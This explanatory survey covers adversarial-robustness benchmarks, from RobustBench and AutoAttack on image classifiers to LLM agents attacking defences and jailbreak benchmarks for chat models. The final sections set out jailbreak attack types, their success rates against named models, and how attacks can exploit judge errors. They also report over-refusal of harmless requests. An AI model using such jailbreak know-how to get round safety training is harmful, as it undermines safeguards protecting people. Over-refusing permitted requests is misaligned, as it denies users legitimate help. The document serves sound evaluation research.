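The table shows how the highest score on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard rose. The figures come from RobustBench as it stood in April 2026. They include later tests of older models, so they are easier to compare than the figures in the original papers.

| Published | Main ingredient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
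| mid-2019 | Pre-training on other images | 87.1% | 54.9% |
| late 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | Extra images and a much larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | The same with better data augmentation | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| mid-2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| mid-2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The record rose by 22.5 points in less than four years and then by only 7.2 points in the next three. Nearly all the leading models still use some form of adversarial training. The best one fails on about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 3% of its range.

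Several papers on the leaderboard report more than one network, so readers can estimate the effects of data and size separately. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, 70 is the number of layers and 16 is how many times wider they are than in a basic network.

| Change | Networks compared | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real images | WideResNet-70-16, without and with | 57.14% → 65.87% | 8.73 |
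| 20 million synthetic images | WideResNet-34-10 without, WideResNet-28-10 with | 57.09% → 67.73% | 10.64 |
| Larger network, no added images | WideResNet-34-10 → 70-16 | 56.26% → 57.61% | 1.35 |
| Larger network, 1 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 → 70-16 | 60.73% → 64.20% | 3.47 |
| Larger network, 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-82-8 → 94-16 | 71.59% → 73.71% | 2.12 |

Each row comes from a single paper, but the networks may also differ in other training settings. Additional images made the largest difference, and a larger network seems to help more when there are enough images to train it. New network designs have added less. In 2023, a redesigned version of WideResNet-70-16 beat the standard one by 0.38 points, or 38 test images, when both were trained with the same number of synthetic images.

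Synthetic images, which come from a generative model, were at first less useful than real ones. In one 2021 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.6% with extra real images and 64.2% with a million synthetic ones. Later generators were better. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million synthetic images scored 63.4% in 2021, while another trained on 20 million from a newer generator scored 67.3% in 2023.

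The leaderboard lists networks trained on synthetic images as using no extra data, presumably because the image generators learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The entries without extra data therefore include networks trained on only those 50,000 images and one that also used 300 million synthetic ones.

### Scaling and human performance

The current record comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. The group's smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8, scored 71.6%, slightly more than either version of the WideResNet-70-16 from 2023. It has only about 30% as many weights, because the number of weights in a WideResNet grows roughly with the number of layers times the square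 of the width. The earlier networks were therefore larger than necessary, although the smaller network's higher score may be partly due to training on six times as many synthetic images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, which is relevant to whether a model could ever score 100%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack. If a permitted change makes a blurry cat look like a dog to most people, a classifier that answers "dog" is arguably right, but the leaderboard counts the answer as a failure. If there are many such images, the highest score a model should aim for is below 100%.

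### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images, and robustness papers rarely report how an ordinary model would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The table's last column gives the average difference from an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Leaderboard | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Difference, in points |
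|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 |

About half of these comparisons use a similar network because no figure was available for the exact design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 difference shrinks to 14.0 points. Bunzel also compared the defended models with the best ordinary model on each data set, but those gaps reflect differences in design and training data as well as the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

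On CIFAR-10, robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. The current leader classifies 93.7% of these images correctly, compared with 94.8% for RobustBench's ordinary reference network, although that network is much smaller. Two defences that combine a robust network with an ordinary one reach 95.2%, but their robust accuracy is 4 to 6 percentage points below the leader's.

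### Detectable attacks and small images

Lorenz and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple programs can detect them almost perfectly. In an earlier paper, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), they analysed how strongly an image varies at coarse and fine scales. A detector that used only the image identified AutoAttack's changes with 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet, and one that used the network's internal features reached 100% and 98.7%. A system that rejected the images flagged by a detector would stop attacks that fool the classifier alone.

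But AutoAttack is designed only to make the classifier fail, not to avoid detection, and it often uses the whole perturbation budget. Several detectors that Carlini and Wagner retested in 2017 had also done well until the attacker took them into account. High detection rates against AutoAttack therefore don't show that a detector would stop an attacker who knew about it. They do show that RobustBench scores give little evidence about a complete system with a detector, since the benchmark tests classifiers alone.

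A model that withstands every change up to 8/255 also withstands every smaller one, so accuracy at a smaller budget can only be the same or higher. This weakens the objection to the size of the budget, but the ranking of models may still change with the budget, which testing at a single budget cannot show. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Another leaderboard, MultiRobustBench, tests CIFAR-10 defences against many attacks and ranks them by both average and worst-case performance.

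Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on CIFAR-10 carry over to larger images. They found that AutoAttack, unlike other attacks, became less effective as image resolution increased. If so, its scores may overstate robustness more for larger images than for CIFAR-10. RobustBench has an ImageNet leaderboard, but with fewer than a third as many models as the CIFAR-10 one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) agree that researchers know much less about adversarial training on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They found that minor changes to a network's design, especially to its first layers, significantly affected robustness on ImageNet. Their work gives some support to the doubts about relying on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein had helped to create RobustBench.

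### Excluded defences

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their entry rules may bias the leaderboard. Randomness can improve robustness, and some methods use it to obtain certificates, but the rules exclude randomised models. The highest-ranked model is therefore the best of the deterministic classifiers that standard attacks can test, and a randomised one could in principle be better. The organisers say that no standard test works well on randomised defences. Admitting them would fill a known gap in the leaderboard, but with scores that might be wrong by a large and unknown amount, as the retests of 2018 and 2020 had shown.

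### Defences fitted to AutoAttack

A fixed test also encourages developers to choose whatever scores best on it, even if the improvement disappears under another attack. In four clear examples on the leaderboard, researchers added a component to an existing robust network. One component, MeanSparse, removes small variations in the network's internal features. Another, the neural ODE block, passes the features through a differential equation.

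| Added component | Data | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four components seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced accuracy to below that of the original network. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE block, it was enough to combine AutoAttack with adversarial images made for the original network. The AutoAttack scores were inflated, as they would be if the developers had deliberately fitted their defences to the suite, though these results don't show that they did.

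The automatic flag appears on the neural ODE model but on none of the three MeanSparse models, so a score without a warning can still be too high. RobustBench places MeanSparse second on CIFAR-10, but it would be first if models were ranked by the AutoAttack column alone. Bunzel ranks them that way and calls MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10.

For most models, the suite's result has held up so far. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, the two columns are identical for 82 of the 98 defended models and differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11. Some of the 82 may not have been tested with a stronger attack. One model allows a firmer check because it comes with a proof that it is robust on at least 32.24% of the test images. It scored 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the suite overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

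### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench is still online, but new results now rarely appear. In April 2026, the newest models on its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and CIFAR-100 leaderboards were from 2024. The CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard had no model newer than 2022 when last recorded in August 2025. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, nobody changed the project's code between the end of March and the end of August 2025.

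RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard attack. Croce and colleagues had promised to replace it if another attack without settings to tune consistently did better on many models with a similar amount of computation. A newer attack, MALT, has lowered two CIFAR-100 scores on the leaderboard, but only by 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points, or one and six images.

Researchers still use the leaderboard as a reference, but they don't always run the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack because it posed no threat to the models it studies, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The resulting scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, a larger gap than the one between the fourth- and fifth-place models.

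## 2022 to 2026: testing the attacks themselves

AutoAttack's scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the suite doesn't show how far below them the true value lies. The networks on public leaderboards are much too large for exact verification, so researchers began to compare attacks with each other. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), the aim is to find out whether an attack comes close to the smallest possible perturbation within a fixed amount of computation.

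### AutoAE

Croce and Hein had chosen AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, left the choice to a program called AutoAE. It starts with an empty suite S and a pool of attacks, each of which it can run for different numbers of iterations. In each round, it adds the attack a and the number of iterations t that give the highest value of

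$$\frac{Q(S\cup\{(a,t)\})-Q(S)}{t},$$

where Q is the share of images that at least one attack in the suite breaks. It stops when no attack breaks any further images or when the next one would exceed the suite's limit on iterations.

Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 50 iterations, or 0.8 per iteration, and AutoAE adds it to the suite first. Attack B breaks 45 in 100 iterations, but A has already broken 30 of these, so B would add only 0.15 images per iteration. Attack C breaks 20 in 50 iterations, and 10 of these are new, so C would add 0.2 per iteration. AutoAE therefore adds C next, although B breaks more than twice as many images on its own.

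Liu and colleagues proved that this greedy method builds a suite whose success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best rate that any suite from the same pool could reach in the same number of iterations. The guarantee holds because adding an attack to a suite never fools more additional images than adding it to a smaller part of that suite. It is a loose guarantee, and it covers only the model and images used to build the suite.

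Liu and colleagues built one attack suite for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each limited to 1,000 iterations, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained network per norm. Both suites included Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses. The two networks ranked only 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. To test whether the suites would also work on stronger defences, they ran both suites unchanged on 45 leading defences and compared the results with the lowest accuracy that any known attack had reached.

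| Leaderboard | Defences | New lowest accuracy | By less than 0.1 points | Largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 15 | 14 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.44 |

AutoAE set a new record on 29 of the 45 defences, but 22 of those improvements were smaller than ten images out of 10,000. Its results therefore nearly matched the leaderboard's for most leading CIFAR defences. This is some evidence that the leaderboard's figures are accurate, but it isn't independent evidence, because both AutoAE and AutoAttack rely on Auto-PGD and may miss the same adversarial examples. AutoAE consistently lowered the ImageNet scores, which suggests that they were less reliable.

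### Equal budgets for every attack

Papers that introduce a new attack usually show it beating earlier ones, but the papers use different models, measures of success and amounts of computation. To compare attacks fairly, *AttackBench* limits each one to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Limiting iterations would be less fair, because one iteration takes two passes in some attacks and many more in others.

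The benchmark enforces the limit without changing the attack's code. It wraps the model in a program that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't improve. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, which avoids the library bug that returned the last example instead.

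For attacks that need ε set in advance, such as PGD, the benchmark doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the gap by binary search. The search tries ten values of ε and divides the 2,000 passes among them.

### The optimality index

*AttackBench* scores an attack over the whole robustness curve. It first takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark has found. These perturbations give a reference curve, which reaches zero accuracy at some budget ε₀. If ρ(0) is the model's clean accuracy, A_a the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A_* the area under the reference curve, the attack's optimality on that model is

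$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

An attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0%, and one that matches the reference curve scores 100%. An attack's overall score is its average over several models.

The example in the table uses five images, one of which the model gets wrong even without an attack. For each image, the table lists the smallest ℓ∞ change that each of two attacks found, in brightness steps.

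| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Best of both | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 |

The reference curve starts at 80%, drops to 60% at a budget of 2, to 40% at 3, to 20% at 6 and to zero at 10. The area under it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.2, which is also the average of the five perturbations. With ρ(0) = 0.8 and ε₀ = 10, attack A scores (8 − 4.4)/(8 − 4.2), or 95%, and attack B scores (8 − 4.8)/(8 − 4.2), or 84%.

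A single resistant image can raise all the scores. If image 4 took 40 steps instead of 10 under both attacks, A would score 99% and B 97%, even with the same results on the other images. A gap of one or two points between high scores can therefore hide large differences in the perturbations.

### One attack, several results

*AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. It ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and ran a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. It scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack found. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6%, while the single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best missed some smaller perturbations that others found. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step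 size.

The version of an attack sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. The table compares implementations of Auto-PGD.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original) | 25.6% (IBM's library) | one random start or five |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 97.5% (original) | 77.5% (IBM's library) | one random start or five |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (Adversarial Library) | 36.2% (original) | DLR loss or cross-entropy |
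| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (Adversarial Library) | 39.1% (original) | DLR loss or cross-entropy |

IBM's version did badly because its five starts used up the passes before the search reached small values of ε. Extra starts normally help an attack, so the low score came from combining this default setting with the query limit, not from a mistake in the code. The ImageNet gap is harder to explain. *AttackBench* points to the different loss functions but doesn't isolate their effect, and Croce and Hein had found only a moderate average difference between the two losses. The benchmark also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

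*AttackBench* limits every attack to 2,000 passes, so it had to shorten many versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which repeat a 10,000-step run several times. Its ranking therefore shows which attack does best within that limit, and a different attack might do best with unlimited time.

### Suites that approach the attack frontier

The index rates attacks one at a time, but a tester can combine them. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for building suites that score as high as possible for a given number of queries, by which they mean forward and backward passes. The reference curve, which they call the attack frontier, shows the lowest model accuracy that the whole pool of attacks can reach for each number of queries.

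The pool contains seven attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, including a new version of Auto-PGD that lowers ε whenever it succeeds and raises it whenever it fails. Most can start from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Running the entire pool on every new model would take many queries, so a greedy algorithm allocates them in steps of at least 100, each time choosing the option that raises the average optimality index most per additional query. AutoAE uses the same principle but counts the images successfully attacked at a single ε.

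For each norm, the program produced three suites, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, for example, the smallest suite uses 3,200 queries for the new Auto-PGD and 800 for an attack called FMN. Each larger suite extends the one before it, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later.

Scionis and colleagues built the suites on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table gives the number of these 13 models on which each suite matched or beat AutoAttack, first by the optimality index and then by robust accuracy at the usual ε.

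| Norm | Measure | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ1 | usual ε | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | usual ε | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ | usual ε | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The new suites are clearly stronger under ℓ2. At 12,000 queries, they reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet model they lowered it to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, the norm most leaderboards use, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the usual ε. It reduced accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more and never used more than 6,691 queries per image on these models, so anyone who needs only the ℓ∞ accuracy at that ε has little reason to switch.

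A single run of the new suites gives the whole curve, while AutoAttack needs a separate run for each ε. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε for each model and joined the results with straight lines. These lines make AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve dips below them, so its results on the whole curve are less certain than those at the usual ε. For ℓ0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the largest suite scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 models.

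### Ranking defences over all budgets

Scionis and colleagues' tests at ten budgets also showed how much AutoAttack's rankings depend on ε. Under ℓ2, for example, one CIFAR-10 model leads another by 71.1% to 58.9% at the usual budget of 0.5, but the second does better at larger budgets.

A defence frontier makes it possible to rank defences without choosing an ε. For each image, an attack suite finds the smallest perturbation that fools each model, and the largest of these is the frontier's value for that image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Suppose two images need perturbations of 2 and 6 to fool one model, and 5 and 4 to fool another. The frontier is then 5 and 6. The perturbations sum to 8 for the first model, 9 for the second and 11 for the frontier, so the first model scores 8/11, or 73%, and the second 9/11,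 or 82%.

The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞, with a score of 87.7%, had lower accuracy at 8/255 than two lower-ranked models (66.5% against 67.8% for each). It ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2. A model trained to resist ℓ1 changes ranked first under ℓ1 and third under both ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞. The scores barely changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, except for some models under ℓ0.

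A ranking over all budgets still reflects a choice about which budgets matter. The area under the curve includes every budget up to the point where no model classifies any image correctly. Some of these are ℓ∞ budgets well above 8/255, where a permitted change may alter what the image shows. An operator who worries only about small changes could reasonably prefer the old ranking. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

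They also suggest using the smallest suite to reject weak defences early. More queries can only lower a defence's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further testing of the new defence can't reverse the order, though a better attack on the established defence could.

### The frontier depends on the pool

Both indices compare an attack or a defence with the best result in a pool rather than with the true optimum, so an attack can score highly just because no other attack in the pool did much better. Suppose a third attack in the five-image example finds perturbations of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the first four images. The reference curve now reaches zero at 5, and attack A's score drops from 95% to 44%, although attack A hasn't changed.

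The risk is greatest when a defence masks its gradients, because every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool uses gradients. If the attacks all fail on the same images, they can all score close to 100% while the defence looks robust. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully and propose adding black-box attacks. AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack, which has exposed several masked defences. *AttackBench* also covers only gradient-based attacks.

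### Can language models write the attacks?

Even with a larger pool of attacks, testing a defence well still takes an expert who studies it and designs an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do that work. They chose it partly because it is a real research task whose results are easy to check. A program runs the defended classifier on the altered images and counts its mistakes.

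AutoAdvExBench began with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them, first with automatic filters and then by hand, to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code could not be made to run within a few hours, usually because it relied on outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, which are published methods rewritten to be easy to analyse.

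For each defence, the language model receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. As an agent, it can write and run programs and revise them after seeing the results. Carlini and colleagues led it through four stages, starting with getting the classifier to run and ending with a complete iterative attack. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unmodified images.

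| Language model | Research code (of 51) | Course exercises (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | not stated |
| o1 | 3 | not stated |
| o3-mini | 3 | not stated |

(The paper's text gives six successes on research code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a figure caption gives nine.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke three quarters of the exercises but few of the research defences. The two Claude models ranked in opposite order on the two sets. Carlini and colleagues concluded that performance on tidy exercises poorly predicts performance on real code.

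Programming caused much of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted only 31 of the 51 research defences into a form it could attack and obtained gradients from 22. No language model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When the agent obtained gradients that didn't help guide an attack, it never found the right remedy. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence made little difference.

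Even a perfect attacker would not score 51 out of 51, because the collection includes adversarially trained networks that are partly robust. One of them, pre-trained on other images, keeps well over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues also warn that breaking a defence in their benchmark doesn't prove that the original is broken, since they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings.

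These scores are for language models from early 2025 using one agent design, and the design had a large effect. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Carlini and colleagues note that such models may need a different agent design. Attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so even a modest success rate could make such an agent a useful first check on a new defence.

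## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks for language models and the problem of judging success

Researchers at first tested language models much as they tested image classifiers. The attacker rewords a text without changing its meaning, so the correct label stays the same, and the attack succeeds if the model's answer changes. For instance, replacing one word of a negative film review with a synonym might make a classifier label it positive.

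Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, collected 16 published attacks in one Python library. Until then, each attack had its own code. They built every attack from four parts: a goal function that defines success, constraints on the permitted changes, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that chooses among them. The constraints replace the perturbation budget. AdvGLUE (2021) is a benchmark for attacks on language tasks such as recognising sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

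Chat models don't fit this scheme because they write free text instead of choosing a label. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer such requests anyway.

### No perturbation budget and no correct label

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as

$$\text{find } P\in\mathcal{T}^*\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{JUDGE}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G\big)=\text{true},$$

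where G is the harmful goal, P is the text the attacker sends and 𝒯* is the set of all texts of any length. Nothing here corresponds to ε. As Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, point out, the attacker is not making small changes to an input that must keep its meaning, but looking for any input that produces the unwanted output. Testers therefore have to measure the attacker's effort in other ways, such as the number of attempts.

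There is also no correct label to compare with the response, so a judge has to decide whether the response fulfils the harmful goal. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and it can be wrong.

For image classifiers, accuracy under attack can only overstate robustness, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. Scores for chat models can be wrong in either direction. An attack may miss jailbreaks, which makes the model look safer than it is, but a lenient judge may count useless responses as successful attacks, which makes the model look less safe.

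### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

Benchmarks for chat models usually report the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version for n harmful requests and up to K responses to each:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{ for at least one } t\le K\,\big].$$

Here q_i is a request, y_it is the model's response on attempt t, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. A request counts as a success if at least one response to it succeeds, so the rate is a share of requests, not of responses.

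More attempts can only raise this figure. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and about 98% after 400. An attack with a reported success rate of 60% after 90 attempts may therefore be no better per attempt than one with a reported rate of 1% after a single attempt.

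Real requests differ in difficulty, so a tester can't put the average p into the formula. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1%, but the success rate after 90 attempts is 42% instead of 60%. The formula also doesn't apply to attacks that learn from earlier failures, because their attempts are not independent.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge independently has a 1% chance of counting each harmless response as a successful attack, and is applied to 50 responses per request, the measured success rate will be about 39.5% for an attack that never works.

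*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the AdvBench benchmark, already mixed results based on different numbers of attempts. The researchers took one response per request from the GPT and Claude models, but took eight from Google's PaLM 2 and counted a success if any of them complied. They also reported results for several attack texts together, counting a success if at least one worked. On GPT-3.5 this raised the success rate from 47.4% for the best single text to 86.6%. Counting the best of several attacks is reasonable in a security test, as in the worst-case score for image classifiers, but the result is not comparable with that of a single attack.

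### Four benchmarks

AdvBench was followed in 2024 by HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings | 510, including 110 with images | 100 harmful and 100 harmless | 313 |
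| Attacks in the first tests | 4 | 18 | 4 | 37 |
| Judge | Exact match for strings, mainly refusal phrases for instructions | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, text matching for copyright | Llama 3 70B with written instructions | GPT-4o-mini with a scoring guide, or fine-tuned Gemma 2B |
| Success | The string itself, or a reasonable attempt at the instruction | A clear attempt, even a flawed one | The judge's yes or no | A score from 0 to 1 for usefulness |

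The AdvBench instructions overlap heavily. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in the list of 520, and Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviours. A high success rate on AdvBench can therefore reflect a few repeated topics. Other early collections contained questions that no model could answer, or that models answered without a jailbreak.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT use different criteria for choosing requests. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues wanted many requests for which a model would help more than a search engine. One of them spent ten minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and could fulfil half of them with Google. None of 20 HarmBench requests that came with a specific background text could be fulfilled this way. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer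 well within an hour. Responses to such questions are easier to check and safer to publish, but they give an attacker little new information.

Chao and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0%. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, an open model with weaker safety training, refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's resistance to attack may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer. The harmless requests serve much the same purpose as clean accuracy in image tests, although they are only a rough check and some are borderline.

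### Rules for attacks and submissions

Mazeika and colleagues divided the HarmBench requests into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and did not allow attacks or defences to be tuned on the test requests. They also barred attacks from using the final judge to guide their search, and supplied a second judge for that purpose. Earlier attack papers had used the same judge to guide the search and score the results, so an attack could succeed by exploiting the judge's errors without producing anything harmful. The second judge only partly solves this problem, because it shared 26 of the final judge's 41 errors on the responses that people had labelled. An attack that exploits the second judge's errors could therefore still fool the final judge fairly often.

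HarmBench has a fixed collection of attacks, much like a suite for image classifiers, while JailbreakBench accepts new ones. JailbreakBench's website uses RobustBench's code. Entrants submit their attack texts with the model's responses so that others can rerun them. They may not use the benchmark's judge in their attack, but the organisers otherwise left attack methods unrestricted because a good test of a defence usually needs an attack tuned to it. The organisers may inspect the texts and flag entries with many false successes. They also flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

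The first JailbreakBench results show why the choice of attack still matters. The table gives success rates on the 100 harmful requests.

| Type of attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refinement by another language model | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Gradient-guided search | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

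A tester who used only the first three attacks would have concluded that Llama 2 was almost immune. The fourth attack succeeded on 90% of the requests with an average of 25 queries each, excluding the work of preparing its template and starting point.

Chao and colleagues also tested defences, but only by reusing texts that had worked on the undefended models. Apart from errors by the judge, the resulting success rates are lower bounds on what an attack tailored to each defence could achieve. Mazeika and colleagues left filters and other external safeguards out of their large comparison because each would have needed its own attack.

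Across 33 models, Mazeika and colleagues found that no attack worked well on every model and no model resisted every attack. They also tried adversarial training, teaching a model to refuse a pool of attack texts that they repeatedly updated with a gradient-guided search. The same kind of search then succeeded on 5.9% of requests against this model, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently, such as those in which another language model writes the text.

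### One attack, three success rates

The gradient-guided search had very different success rates against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the three papers that reported results for it. Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they prepared a separate attack text for each AdvBench request. Mazeika and colleagues measured 31.8%, and Chao and colleagues 3%. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

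Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the response could also change a success rate, by up to 30 percentage points when the judge looked for particular phrases. They let models write 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the default in JailbreakBench is 150.

Even with the same responses, two benchmarks may define success differently. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's safety training had held, so they counted any clear attempt to comply. Code with errors in it was still a success. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how much the response would help an attacker, and scored it as

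$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales each rating to between 0 and 1 and averages the two. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 gets (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. A refusal gets zero, and so does an answer rated 1 for both.

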